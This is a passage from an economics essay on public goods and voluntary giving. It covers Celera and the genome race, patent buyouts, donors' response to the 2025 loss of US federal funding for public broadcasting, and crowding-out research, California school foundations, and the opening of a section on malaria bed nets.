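Williams measured the harm from restricting data that already existed. But without Celera, nobody would have had the sequences of those 1,682 genes in 2001. Celera's defenders can also argue that competition sped up the public project, which would have benefited research on every gene.

The dates give some support to the view that competition from Celera sped up the public project. By 1998 the project had sequenced about 10 per cent of the genome. *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, in The Scientist, reports that after Celera's announcement the project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001. They later brought the draft forward by another 18 months. According to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Bob Waterston, who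 ran the sequencing centre in St Louis, gave better machines as one reason for the acceleration and, for the other, showed his audience a photograph of a scowling Craig Venter, Celera's president.

Some of the acceleration would have happened anyway. Sulston recalls that his group had already prepared a bid to the Wellcome Trust to raise its share of the genome from a sixth to a third, and expected the Americans to expand later that year. Michael Morgan, who worked on the bid at the Trust, feared that Celera's announcement would lead the Trust's governors to reject it, because they might see no reason to pay for something a company was about to do. Sulston was Venter's rival and had reason to play down Celera's influence, but a bid planned months earlier can't have been a response to Celera's announcement.

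Celera probably deserves credit for the early draft, since the public project changed its plan to produce one. It is much harder to say how many months Celera took off the finished sequence, because the new machines arrived at the same time.

The public project may also have helped Celera. Critics argued that Celera couldn't have finished in three years without the project's free data, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. If they were right, taxpayers and donors paid for part of what Celera sold.

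### Paying the maker and freeing the knowledge

A government that wants both Celera's effort and free data could pay the company directly. Williams suggests that a lump sum might have been better than the restrictions. One way to pay is to offer a prize for a result, on condition that the winner gives up the right to exclude anyone. A prize would have suited the genome because everyone knew in advance what a finished sequence would look like, but prizes suit most discoveries less well, since a sponsor can't offer one for something nobody has imagined.

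In a patent buyout, the government buys the rights to an invention that already exists. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, and let everyone use the process. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed that the government auction each patent to find out what it was worth to a private owner, then offer the inventor that price multiplied by a fixed markup. The markup would reflect how far an invention's value to society typically exceeds what its owner can collect, a ratio that the working paper, *Patent Buy-Outs*, put at perhaps two. Most patents would then become free to use, but a few would be sold to the highest bidder, so that bidders had a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth.

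The auction would supply much of the information that Minasian wanted from prices, without turning users away, as Samuelson feared prices would. The markup matters because some inventions are worth making even though sales wouldn't cover their cost. Suppose an invention costs $150 million to develop, would earn its owner $100 million and is worth $200 million to society. No company would develop it for the sales alone, but a payment of $200 million would make it profitable.

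The system is open to cheating. Suppose one patent in ten goes to the bidder, and an inventor whose patent is worth $100 million persuades a friend to bid $150 million. Nine times out of ten, the government pays the inventor $300 million instead of $200 million. The tenth time, the friend gets the patent and overpays by $50 million. Together they can expect to gain at least $85 million. The government could make this harder by basing its offer on the third-highest bid. Slate raised a related worry, that well-connected inventors might use political influence to inflate the price. Kremer wanted an auction partly for this reason, and the British lighthouse owners were paid very well without one.

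Buying out Celera might have been fairly cheap, because its advantage was about to expire. Every ten drug companies paying $10 million a year each would have brought in $200 million over two years, about as much as the Wellcome Trust had committed in May 1998.

But a buyout replaces users' fees with money from taxpayers or donors. If the village paid the gatekeeper 900 to open the lit path, the seventy households that had stayed away would gain 350 in total. An equal tax would charge every household 9, and those seventy value the path at only 5 each, so they would have the same complaint as in the original vote. Donors could pay instead, as they did for much of the public genome, but only for as long as they chose to.

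Parliament avoided this problem with the private lighthouses by keeping the dues, but free data would have brought the government no such income. Novartis, a Swiss drug company, was one of Celera's customers, and an American buyout would have shifted its share of the cost to American taxpayers.

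## American public broadcasting after the end of federal funding

In July 2025 the US Congress withdrew nearly all federal money from public radio and television, and the stations asked their audiences to replace it. Like the BBC, the stations could not easily switch to subscriptions, and Americans pay no licence fee. Many people gave more than ever, but gifts seem to have replaced only about half of one year's federal money.

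### Where the federal money went

Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 as a private, non-profit body to pass federal money on to broadcasters. These included the national radio network NPR, its television counterpart PBS, and more than 1,500 local stations, according to CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026). Local stations pay NPR and PBS for the right to carry their programmes.

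President Trump accused NPR and PBS of bias against conservatives, which both networks deny. Voting largely along party lines, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting through fiscal year 2027 (Michigan Public, 2025). The money was meant to cover two years, so the loss is about $550 million a year.

CPB's way of dividing the money had favoured small stations. In 1986, according to Brunner (1997) in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, every station got the same base grant, plus a matching grant that depended on how much it raised from other sources. The base grant could be a large part of a rural station's budget but a very small part of a big-city station's. According to Folkenflik (2026) in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, a review by NPR's own correspondent, federal money made up 8 to 10 per cent of the average public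 radio station's budget and a larger share of a television station's. NPR itself got less than 2 per cent of its revenue directly from the government.

CPB began to wind down in August 2025. Its directors could have kept it as a shell, but they voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026).

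### What donors replaced

*Stations look to turn giving boom into lasting support* (Falk, 2026) reports an estimate that the cut had brought stations $290 million in new revenue by July 2026. About a third came from new donors and the rest from existing donors who gave more. Joyce MacDonald, who runs a fundraising organisation for public media, gave the estimate, citing industry data. It depends on a guess about what people would have given without the cut.

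If the $290 million figure is right, gifts replaced about 53 cents of each dollar lost in the first year. Foundations and rich donors also gave large sums, including $80 million and $33 million to NPR and about $87 million to an emergency fund for stations. Even if none of this overlaps with the $290 million, the total is about $490 million, still $60 million less than the lost funding. The $80 million was for NPR's digital services, so it did little for a station that could not pay its staff.

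The national total matters less to a station than how its own loss compares with what its audience gives. A city station that got 5 per cent of its budget from the federal government and half from listeners needs them to give a tenth more. A rural station that got 30 per cent from the government and 25 per cent from listeners needs their gifts to more than double, and it has fewer people to ask.

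At WNIN, a joint radio and television station in Evansville, Indiana, extra donations replaced only about a fifth of the lost public funding. The station lost about $1.5 million, roughly half its budget, because the state legislature ended its funding too. Members gave a little over $1 million, about 40 per cent or roughly $300,000 more than usual. The station still expected to end the year with a surplus, but only after laying off 20 per cent of its staff and receiving outside help.

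A non-profit consultancy created the Public Media Bridge Fund in August 2025 with money from the Knight, Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. The fund was meant as short-term help for radio stations that had relied on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for more than 30 per cent of their budgets and were in danger of closing. By October 2026 it had supported 186 stations that serve about 30 million people, according to ABC News' *Public Media Co's bridge fund for nonprofit radio stations* (2026). These are the clearest cases of stations whose own audiences were unlikely to replace the lost federal money.

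KSUT, a rural station in southwestern Colorado, did much better. It lost 20 per cent of its annual funds, yet it made no cuts, bought solar panels and put $100,000 into its first endowment (Folkenflik, 2026, *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences*). Its listeners helped, but it also got money from the Bridge Fund and, because it serves tribal audiences, was eligible for federal aid that Congress restored through the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

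In South Dakota, the terms of the remaining public money determined what the broadcaster cut. To keep its state funding, South Dakota Public Broadcasting had promised to keep covering the legislature in full and showing high-school sports. It therefore cut its newsroom, laying off seven of its eleven journalists and cancelling a weekly public affairs show. Donors then gave a record $8 million, and the broadcaster rehired the show's host as a podcaster, but not her producers.

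Few stations have disappeared. NPR had 242 member stations in July 2026, two fewer than a year earlier. Public media has instead lost jobs and programmes, with more than 500 layoffs in the first year.

### How long the gifts will last

Before the cut, the number of people giving to public radio had fallen four years in a row. In 2025 the number of donors rose by more than 10 per cent at both radio and television stations. By May 2026 growth in new donors was slowing at radio stations of every size, and an analyst who tracks the figures thought the public's sense of urgency might be fading. Louisville Public Media, in Kentucky, gained 25 per cent more members in 2025, but its fund drive the following spring raised about as much as in 2024.

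Charities that respond to hurricanes or famines keep very few of the donors who first give during a crisis. Public radio may do better, since its donors use the service every day. About 47 per cent of Louisville's new donors signed up as regular supporters. Delmarva Public Radio, in Maryland, which had relied on CPB for about a third of its money, raised 20 per cent more from members in 2026 than in 2025, which was itself an unusually good year. It had spent part of its Bridge Fund grant on a better donor database, so its success may not be typical.

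Federal money was steadier than donations while it lasted. Congress promised it in advance, so a station could count on it when hiring a reporter. But after nearly six decades, Congress ended it with a single law. No single decision can make thousands of donors stop giving, although many may stop in a year with little news.

### The neutrality result

Some conservative critics had argued that people who value public media could pay for it themselves. Under one economic theory, donors would replace every lost federal dollar. The theory relies on an effect called crowding out, in which private gifts fall when the government pays more and rise when it pays less.

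Suppose Ruth and Tom each have $900 to divide between their own spending and a local station. Each wants to maximize the product of their own spending and the station's budget. If Tom gives $300, Ruth is in effect dividing $1,200, her own $900 plus Tom's $300. An equal split gives the largest product, so she keeps $600 and gives $300. Tom reasons the same way, and the station gets $600.

Now the government taxes each of them $100 and gives the station $200. If both cut their gifts to $200, the station still has $600 and each of them still has $600 to spend. Neither can do better by giving a different amount, so the grant changes only how the money reaches the station. If the government later ends the grant and refunds the tax, both gifts go back to $300 and the station loses nothing.

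The economist Peter Warr proved this neutrality result in the early 1980s for donors with different incomes and tastes, as long as everybody gives something. In 1986, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed what happens when some people give nothing. Brunner sets out two ways neutrality fails in that case.

First, the tax may be larger than the gift. If the government takes $400 from each of them, the station gets $800, neither gives anything more, and each has $500 left. Both are better off by their own measure, because 500 times 800 is more than 600 times 600. The tax makes each of them pay for a benefit to the other, which neither would do voluntarily.

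Second, the tax may fall on someone who never gives. If a neighbour with no interest in the station pays the $150 in tax that funds the grant, Ruth and Tom each cut their gifts by $50, and the station's budget rises to $650, an increase of only a third of the grant.

Most Americans give nothing to public radio, so non-givers might seem enough to explain why crowding out is incomplete. In this model, though, they make very little difference once there are many donors. Let there be $n$ identical donors with income $M$, and a grant $T$ that other people pay for. Each donor gives the amount $g$ that leaves them with as much as the station has:

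$$M - g = T + ng, \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{M - T}{n+1}.$$

With $n$ donors, total gifts fall by $n/(n+1)$ of the grant, which is two-thirds for two donors and 99 per cent for a hundred. If people gave only because they cared about the station's budget, federal money would therefore have added almost nothing to public radio, and losing it would hardly matter.

### Warm glow and unsatisfied minorities

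Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, dropped the assumption that donors don't care whose money the station gets. People may value their own gift in a way they don't value a tax payment, because of guilt, social pressure or the warm glow of giving. If Ruth and Tom cared only about the act of giving, and always gave a third of their after-tax income, the $100 tax would cut each gift from $300 to about $267. The station would have $733 instead of $600, so only a third of the grant would be lost. Most people give a much smaller share of their income, and someone who gives 1 per cent would cut the gift by $1.

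In Andreoni's model, donors care about both the act of giving and the result, so crowding out can range from none to complete. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute. For example, giving to a station that a president has attacked may feel better than giving to a secure one, and a theorist could attribute almost any surge in gifts to a stronger "warm glow".

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in the 1970s that a government following the median voter leaves some people wanting more of a public good than it provides, and that these people support non-profit organisations to supply the rest. The first village, where thirty households cared a lot about lamps and seventy cared a little, voted to spend 100. The thirty would together have wanted to spend 324, counting only their own benefits, so they had a reason to raise another 224 among themselves.

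But each of them gets a benefit of only 0.06 from an extra unit of spending, so a selfish household would leave the giving to its neighbours. Weisbrod's argument therefore explains who is likely to give, but something like warm glow is needed to explain why they do.

His argument fits the events of 2025 quite well. Once the majority in Congress stopped paying, people who wanted public broadcasting paid more. It fits the rural stations less well, because a minority can fund its own broadcasting only if it has money. In a 1986 survey that Brunner cites, public radio's donors had an average income in the top quarter of earners. Listeners in a poor county may want local news just as badly but have nobody who can pay for it.

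### What earlier studies found

Economists have long used public radio to test these theories because they can see what both the government and the listeners pay. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, matched individual households' gifts to their stations' revenue, including government grants. He found that larger grants were associated with smaller gifts, but gifts fell by much less than a dollar for each dollar of grant. Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma’s crowd-out estimate*, reproduced his figures from the original data, but his result did not hold up when they applied his method to very similar data from 1996.

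Brunner compared gifts to stations in 183 localities across the United States in 1986, controlling for income, education and population. Each extra dollar of government support was associated with only 7.5 cents less in gifts. He warned that this estimate might be too low, because some of the state money may have been matching grants, which reward stations for raising more.

People who like public radio give to it and also elect politicians who fund it, so grants and gifts tend to be high in the same places, which can hide crowding out. In *Does Government Funding Change Behavior*, Payne (2009) explains that researchers need some change in funding that is unrelated to how donors feel. When she used state welfare payments to predict grants in an earlier study of charities, her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to about 50 per cent.

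Researchers using better methods also found that charities themselves cause much of the drop in private giving that follows a grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising*, followed 8,062 American social service charities through their tax returns from 1985 to 2002. A grant of $1,000 reduced private gifts by $727. The charities also spent $137 less on fundraising, and since a dollar of fundraising brought in more than $5, this cut accounted for the whole fall in gifts. Donors who got the same number of appeals as before gave slightly more. The charity still gained $410 overall, after subtracting the lost gifts from the grant and adding the savings on fundraising.

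Charity managers tend to see fundraising as a necessary evil, and rating agencies mark down charities that spend a lot on it. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In*, adds that many charities set a target for the year and stop asking when they reach it. A cut in grants would then make them try harder to raise money. American stations did this, and Louisville had its best 24 hours of fundraising ever during an emergency drive. But stations had already been trying to find new donors for years without success, so extra effort can't fully explain the surge in donations, and the cut also gave them a much better reason to ask.

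Grants can even attract donations. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith used more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants to compare winning charities with unsuccessful applicants that had similar scores. Winning seemed to bring in other income, especially for small charities, perhaps because donors took the grant as a sign of quality. CPB's base grant was a much weaker sign of quality, since every station in the system received it.

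The closest precedent for the end of federal funding in 2025 is the cut to the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency that funds artists and arts organisations. After Republicans unexpectedly won Congress in 1994, they reduced its budget by 40 per cent. Dokko (2007), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts*, used tax returns from 1995 and 1996 to estimate that private gifts to arts organisations rose by 60 cents to a dollar for every dollar of grants lost. The organisations also spent about 25 cents more on fundraising per dollar lost, so the net gain from gifts was between 35 and 75 cents.

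*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) pooled earlier estimates and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out and one-third showed the opposite. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced gifts by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it raised them by 6 cents.

Part of the gap probably comes from the bias that Payne describes, which pushes estimates from real donations towards zero or above. Another part may arise because players in an experiment can see exactly what the "government" has paid, while ordinary donors may not know what grants a charity gets until its tax filings appear. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, compared four theories of how public and private money affect each other and concluded that none explains the mixed results well.

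### Why the 2025 cut is an imperfect test

The political fight that ended the federal money also changed how people felt about giving, so the cut does not meet Payne's condition and the 53 cents is not a reliable measure of crowding out. The figure lies well above the estimates from public radio in the 1980s and a little below the range Dokko found for the arts.

Ryan Howlett, who runs the foundation that supports South Dakota Public Broadcasting, called the donors' response "white-hot rage-giving", and it began before Congress had passed the bill. Some donors were presumably protesting against the president more than replacing lost funding. They might have given just as much if the bill had narrowly failed, and much less if a committee had quietly let the grants lapse. Dokko's case has a milder version of the same problem. Payne treats the 1994 election as a suitable experiment because arts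 funding did not decide it, but Republicans were attacking publicly funded art exhibitions at the time, which may have annoyed arts donors enough to make them give.

Donors were also unusually aware of the cut, because it was national news and stations talked about it on air for months. In this respect 2025 was more like a laboratory game than an ordinary year. Donors would probably react less to a change they hadn't heard of.

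The theory also assumes that donors get their taxes back. The $550 million a year comes to about $1.60 for each of some 340 million Americans, and nobody received a refund, so people who gave $100 to a station were not passing on refunded taxes. This makes a large response more surprising under the neutrality result and strengthens the suspicion that anger motivated much of the giving.

The loss of the federal matching grant may have held gifts down, because a donor's dollar no longer brings the station extra federal money. The figures also cover only about a year, and some donors may take longer to notice that a local programme has gone.

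A better test would compare stations that lost 5 per cent of their budgets with stations that lost 30 per cent, over several years, after the anger has faded. If donors give more to replace lost funding, gifts should stay highest, relative to their old level, at the stations that lost the most. This comparison will be difficult because the Bridge Fund sent its money to those same stations, and their listeners may have given less once they heard about this help.

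## Parents' foundations in California's public schools

Parents who give to their children's school share the benefit with far fewer people than listeners who give to a radio station, which anyone in range can hear. Such gifts spread in California after the courts and the voters ended each school district's power to set its own property tax.

### From voting to giving

Until the 1970s, California's school districts raised more than half of their money by taxing local property. The state capped the tax rate, but a majority of a district's voters could agree to exceed the cap, and by 1968–69 all but eleven districts had done so. Districts full of factories and offices could raise far more money at a low rate than other districts could. In *Serrano v. Priest* (1971), the state's supreme court ruled that the resulting differences in school revenue denied people the equal protection of the laws.

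The legislature then limited each district's revenue per pupil and let the limits rise faster where spending had been low. Voters could still override their district's limit until 1978, when Californians passed Proposition 13. It capped the property tax at 1 per cent, less than half the previous average rate, and let the legislature divide the proceeds. Since then the state has in effect decided what most districts can spend. According to Brunner and Sonstelie's *California's School Finance Reform* (2006), the gap in revenue between districts at the 95th and 5th percentiles was 70 per cent in 1969–70. By 1999–2000 the gap in revenue under the limits was 11 per cent. Over the same thirty years, spending per pupil fell by about 22 per cent relative to the rest of the country.

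Some parents who wanted more moved their children to private schools. Among the richest tenth of families, the share of children in private school rose from 13.1 per cent in 1970 to 22.6 per cent in 2000, although school finance was not the only cause. Other parents campaigned for a parcel tax, which charges each piece of land regardless of its value and needs two-thirds of the vote. Districts held 369 parcel tax elections up to 2005, and voters approved the tax in 189 of them.

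Many parents set up educational foundations, charities that raise money for a district's schools. Sonstelie, Brunner and Ardon (2000), in *For Better or For Worse?*, counted six before 1971, 22 in 1978 and more than 500 by the late 1990s. Parents' associations and booster clubs, which usually support sports teams and bands, also began to raise more money.

### How much parents gave

In 1994 these organisations raised $226 million, which left about $146 million after costs, or $28 per pupil. Giving was highest in the districts that had lost the most from the reforms. Among elementary districts, Sonstelie and colleagues found that 37 per cent of schools in the districts with the highest revenue limits in 1974–75 had a group raising at least $25,000, compared with 12 per cent in the districts with the lowest. Donations seem to have partly made up for parents' lost ability to vote for more school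 spending.

But the replacement was small and uneven. In 1994, 92 per cent of pupils attended a school that raised less than $100 per pupil. By 2001, only 191 of the state's 986 districts had a district-wide charity large enough to appear in the tax records. Here is how some of them compare.

| Gifts per pupil in 2001 | Districts | Average gift per pupil | Average family income | Average enrolment |
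|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 63 | $5 | $68,690 | 20,415 |
| $100 to $249 | 25 | $164 | $123,207 | 4,903 |
| $500 or more | 12 | $1,776 | $223,759 | 660 |

The old property tax favoured rich families much less than one might expect, because many poorer cities had plenty of industry to tax. In 1969–70, spending per pupil was weakly correlated with family income in elementary districts and almost uncorrelated with it elsewhere. Gifts, by contrast, rise steeply with income.

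The table also shows that giving falls as enrolment rises. The theory of free riding predicts this, since a larger school spreads each parent's dollar over more children.

Brunner and Sonstelie (2003), in *School finance reform and voluntary fiscal federalism*, supposed that parents cooperate only in part, and tested this idea on the 1994 gifts. A school with 1 per cent more pupils received about 0.56 per cent less per pupil, so gifts per pupil $g$ vary with enrolment $N$ roughly as

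$$g \propto N^{-0.56}.$$

An exponent of 0 would mean no free riding. An exponent of −1 would mean that extra families added nothing to the total. Suppose a school of 500 raises $200 per pupil, or $100,000. A similar school of 1,000 would raise about $136 per pupil, or $136,000. (The 2006 paper says that doubling a school cuts gifts per pupil by 56 per cent, but the formula gives about a third.)

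Brunner and Sonstelie called this decline surprisingly slow. One likely reason is that schools ask for a specific amount. On the first day of classes, families in Palo Alto got a letter requesting $2,000 for the local foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Impossible to Justify*. The villagers with their collection tin had no agreed way to divide the cost of the lamps, but a letter like this sets each family's share.

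Taxes still raised more than gifts did, and from larger groups. In 2003–04, fourteen districts collected at least $1,000 per pupil from parcel taxes, with an average of $1,536. These districts had about three times as many pupils as the twelve districts with the largest gifts in 2001, and lower family incomes.

School charities have also grown outside California. Their national revenue rose from $197 million in 1995 to $880 million in 2010, according to the Thomas B. Fordham Institute's summary of *The Rise of School-Supporting Nonprofits* (Nelson and Gazley, 2014). The 2010 figure was $20.31 per pupil, when schools spent $10,615 per pupil. The study found that richer districts received more per pupil, and found no evidence that the growth was related to cuts in public funding. So the Californian pattern, in which parents gave more where they had lost more tax revenue, may not hold elsewhere.

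Differences in giving between California's school districts have lasted. Hill, Kiewiet and Arsneault (2021) found in *Public Schools, Private Money* that the richest tenth of districts received on average more than $400 per pupil in gifts, and the bottom half less than $50. In 2013 parents in Hillsborough, a rich town near San Francisco, were asked to give $2,300 per child. Foundations in Oakland and San Francisco raised less than $100 per pupil, and Modesto had no foundation, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2013).

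However, gifts are not the main source of inequality. HSJ Chronicle's *Why California School Funding Varies So Widely Across Districts* reports that one low-income school spends about $16,700 per pupil, while an elementary school in affluent Portola Valley spends nearly $46,000. Rich districts like Portola Valley can collect so much property tax that they need little state aid. A gift of $2,300 per child would account for less than a tenth of that gap.

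### Who pays for a tax-deductible gift

The political scientist Rob Reich objects more to the public subsidy for these gifts than to the gifts. His 2005 article *A Failure of Philanthropy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two districts less than ten miles apart. Woodside had one school with fewer than 500 pupils, and its foundation raised more than $10 million between 1998 and 2003. Ravenswood had 4,500 pupils and no foundation of its own, and struggled to provide textbooks.

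American donors can subtract gifts to charities from their taxable income. In 2004 someone in the top tax bracket, 35 per cent, who gave $1,000 saved $350 in tax, so the gift cost $650. The same gift would have cost a donor in the 10 per cent bracket $900. About 70 per cent of households that gave saved no tax by giving, because they took the standard deduction, a fixed amount that doesn't depend on gifts.

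Suppose two schools each have 400 families, and every family is willing to give up $650. If all the families at one school are in the top bracket, the tax deduction lets each of them give $1,000. The school receives $400,000, and the federal government loses $140,000 in tax. If nobody at the other school can claim the deduction, that school receives $260,000. In practice the gap would be much wider, because few poor parents could spare $650.

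Reich estimates that the federal government paid about $3.5 million of Woodside's $10 million. Woodside had fewer than 500 pupils, so that is at least $1,100 per pupil a year. Brunner and Sonstelie estimate that in 1999–2000 a low-income child brought a Californian elementary district about $451 more in revenue than other children did. The tax deduction may therefore have given more public money to a pupil in Woodside than the school finance system added for a typical poor child. The comparison is rough, because Reich assumes that nearly all the donors were in the top tax bracket and the extra money for poor children varied widely between districts.

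Some tax scholars reply that money given away is not really the donor's income, so leaving it untaxed is not a subsidy. Reich finds this implausible because much giving looks like consumption. His answer is especially persuasive when parents pay for music lessons at their own child's school. But taxpayers who itemised could also deduct local property taxes, so the federal government was already subsidising rich districts before 1978. The objection to this subsidy therefore applies to local school taxes as well as to gifts.

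Reich suggests replacing the deduction with a tax credit that gives every donor the same percentage back. This would remove the advantage for donors in high tax brackets, but Woodside would still raise far more than Ravenswood. He also suggests smaller incentives for charities that do not help the poor, and perhaps none for those that widen inequality.

This capture differs from the one on the English coast, where the owners of the lighthouses turned a service for all ships into a private income. The Woodside foundation served a narrow group from the start, and its donors gained a tax privilege that Americans associate with helping the needy. Nobody had to scheme to get it, because the law treats a charity for a rich school the same as a charity for a soup kitchen. As Mancur Olson would predict, almost nobody has a reason to fight this, because Woodside's $3.5 million cost the average American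 household about three cents.

Defenders of parents' gifts argue that the gifts keep rich families in public schools. A family that can add to the local school's budget may never move to a private one, and may keep voting for school taxes. This is plausible, since many rich families moved to private schools after the 1970s. Prince Edward County also showed how little some parents will do for public schools that their own children do not attend. But nobody knows how many families would leave if they could not give.

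The gifts are too small to matter across California as a whole, as defenders say, but they matter more among schools within one city, which get similar public money. The economist Jennifer Imazeki guessed that gifts were "a drop in the bucket overall", according to 6abc's *Public schools increasingly rely on private donations*. In Chicago, *Are Friends of Schools the Enemies of Equity?* (Barrow, Komisarow and Sartain, 2023) estimated that private fundraising offset 26 to 39 per cent of the extra public money that the poorest schools received compared with the richest.

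### Sharing gifts across a district

Some districts redistribute part of the money parents give. For many years Portland, Oregon, let each school's foundation keep the first $10,000 it raised and took a third of the rest for other schools. Above that threshold, this roughly cancelled the tax deduction for a donor in a 35 per cent bracket, because a $1,000 gift cost the donor $650 after the deduction and provided about $667 to the donor's own school.

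Pooling may lead parents to give less, and there is little evidence about how much less. If parents treated a pool of ten schools with 500 pupils each as one school of 5,000, gifts per pupil would fall by more than 70 per cent, according to Brunner and Sonstelie's formula. That estimate is probably too high for Portland, where two-thirds of each extra dollar stayed at the school, and may be too low where parents resent paying for strangers. California's district foundations already share money among several schools, and few of the large ones raise much. In 1994 only ten of the 304 districts that ran both elementary and high schools had a foundation that raised more than $100 per pupil.

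Pooling donations might not achieve much even if parents kept giving. Barrow and colleagues found that it would hardly change most Chicago schools' budgets. Almost all the schools there raised some money, but most of it went to schools with relatively affluent pupils.

### Status and social pressure

Warm glow, the private satisfaction of giving, can explain why parents give when they could free ride. They may also want others to see them give, or fear what others will think if they refuse.

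Harbaugh (1998), in *What do donations buy?*, studied gifts to a prestigious American law school that had begun publishing its donors' names in categories, such as everyone who gave between $500 and $999. He compared gifts made the year before the change with gifts made two years after it. Among the 15 most common amounts, the share of gifts rose at every amount that had become the minimum for a category and fell at all but one of the others. Donors who cared only about the school, or about how giving made them feel, would have had no reason to move to those minimums.

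Suppose a graduate would give $400 in secret and $700 if the school published the exact sum. If the school lists only people who give at least $1,000, the graduate can give $1,000 with recognition or $400 without it, and some people in that position will give $1,000. If the minimum were $5,000, the graduate would probably give only $400. Harbaugh showed that, under fairly general assumptions, a charity that knows roughly how its donors vary can raise more by listing gifts in well-chosen categories than by publishing exact amounts.

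Publicity might also raise gifts because donors want their example to encourage other people to give. Dean Karlan and Margaret McConnell tried to separate this motive from the wish to look good, in experiments with 4,168 past donors and 94 students. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States*, the wish to look good largely explained why recognition raised gifts.

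Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, measured the discomfort of refusing to give. They sent fundraisers door to door in suburban Chicago. Some households got a flyer beforehand saying when the fundraiser would call, so that people could arrange to be at home or avoid the visit. The flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. The researchers estimated that saying no was as unpleasant as losing $3.80 when the charity was in the household's own state and $1.40 when it was elsewhere, and that the visits left the average household worse off.

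A parent who ignores a school's letter still has to meet the other parents, so the pressure to give could be stronger there. This may be one reason Californian parents free ride less than the theory predicts. But this pressure works like a tax that nobody voted for, and asking every family for the same $2,000 ignores differences in income. Some parents probably give because they would be embarrassed not to, and they may gain less from the music lessons than the gift costs them.

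### Salamon's four weaknesses

In 1987 the political scientist Lester Salamon listed four weaknesses of voluntary provision, which he called insufficiency, particularism, paternalism and amateurism. He thought governments were strong where charities were weak, so the state should often raise the money and let charities provide the service. California's public schools reverse this arrangement, since the state runs them and parents' foundations add money.

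Insufficiency means that charities cannot raise enough money, or raise it reliably, because people free ride. This describes fundraising for most Californian schools well. Parents in a dozen small, rich districts raised about as much per pupil as the highest parcel taxes did, but most districts received very little from donations.

Amateurism means relying on well-meaning volunteers without the right training. Parent volunteers usually raise the money, but trained teachers often spend it, so the teaching need not suffer. But fundraising is expensive. Among the organisations that reported their costs in 1994, costs took about 35 cents of each dollar, whereas collecting the BBC licence fee takes about 5 per cent of its income. Part of the difference arises because school groups also sell things and some run bingo games, so their costs include more than asking for money.

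Paternalism means that people with money decide what others need. It hardly applies in Woodside, where the donors' own children benefit from the art, music, physical education and technology the money pays for. It is a greater concern in the big cities, whose foundations rely mainly on large companies. Seven of these foundations raised $11.8 million in 1994.

Particularism means favouring some groups and leaving others out, and it is the most serious problem in California. The foundations are legally charities, but families usually have to live in the district to benefit. Sonstelie and colleagues found that in 1990, houses in some school districts around Los Angeles cost up to 45 per cent more than similar houses in the city's own district. Buyers were paying for everything they valued about the schools, including classmates and test scores, so parents' gifts probably explain only a small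 part of the difference.

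## Malaria nets and foreign aid, where no common government can tax

California could narrow the gap between its school districts because one state taxes them all. No government taxes both Americans and Malawians, so money to fight malaria crosses borders only when donors or foreign governments choose to send it. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, including 464,000 children under five, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement on allAfrica (2026).

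An insecticide-treated bed net, a common defence against malaria, is largely a private good, because one family sleeps under it and a shop can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay. But it also has benefits that nobody can charge for. It kills mosquitoes and leaves fewer infected people for them to bite, so neighbours without nets fall ill less often. Research into better nets, drugs and vaccines produces knowledge that every country can use. People far away are also glad when fewer children die, whoever paid for the nets, which makes malaria control a moral public good, like the lifeboats.

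Some of these benefits cross borders. WHO has confirmed or suspects partial resistance to the main malaria treatment in 10 African countries, up from 8 in its previous report. A government that slows the spread of resistance also protects patients in neighbouring countries, but it can't tax them.

### What happened when clinics charged for nets

Aid organisations long disagreed about whether to give nets away or sell them cheaply. An unsubsidised net cost $5 to $7, more than most families could afford. Supporters of a small charge argued that it would keep nets from going to people who wouldn't use them, and that people would use a net more if they had paid for it.

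In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Cohen and Dupas (2010) tested this by randomly assigning 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya to different prices or a control group. Five clinics gave pregnant women a free net, five charged $0.15, three charged $0.30, three charged $0.60, and four were the control group. Even the highest price covered only a tenth of a net's cost.

On some days, women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that might contain a discount or a free net. The researchers could compare women who had been willing to pay the same price but had paid different amounts. Any difference in how much they used the nets would come from the payment itself, not from differences in who was willing to pay.

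Almost every woman offered a free net took one. Uptake was 7 percentage points lower at $0.15, 17 lower at $0.30 and about 60 lower at $0.60. Cohen and Dupas estimated that it would be 75 per cent lower at $0.75, the usual price at Kenyan clinics, but this is an extrapolation because no clinic in the trial charged that much.

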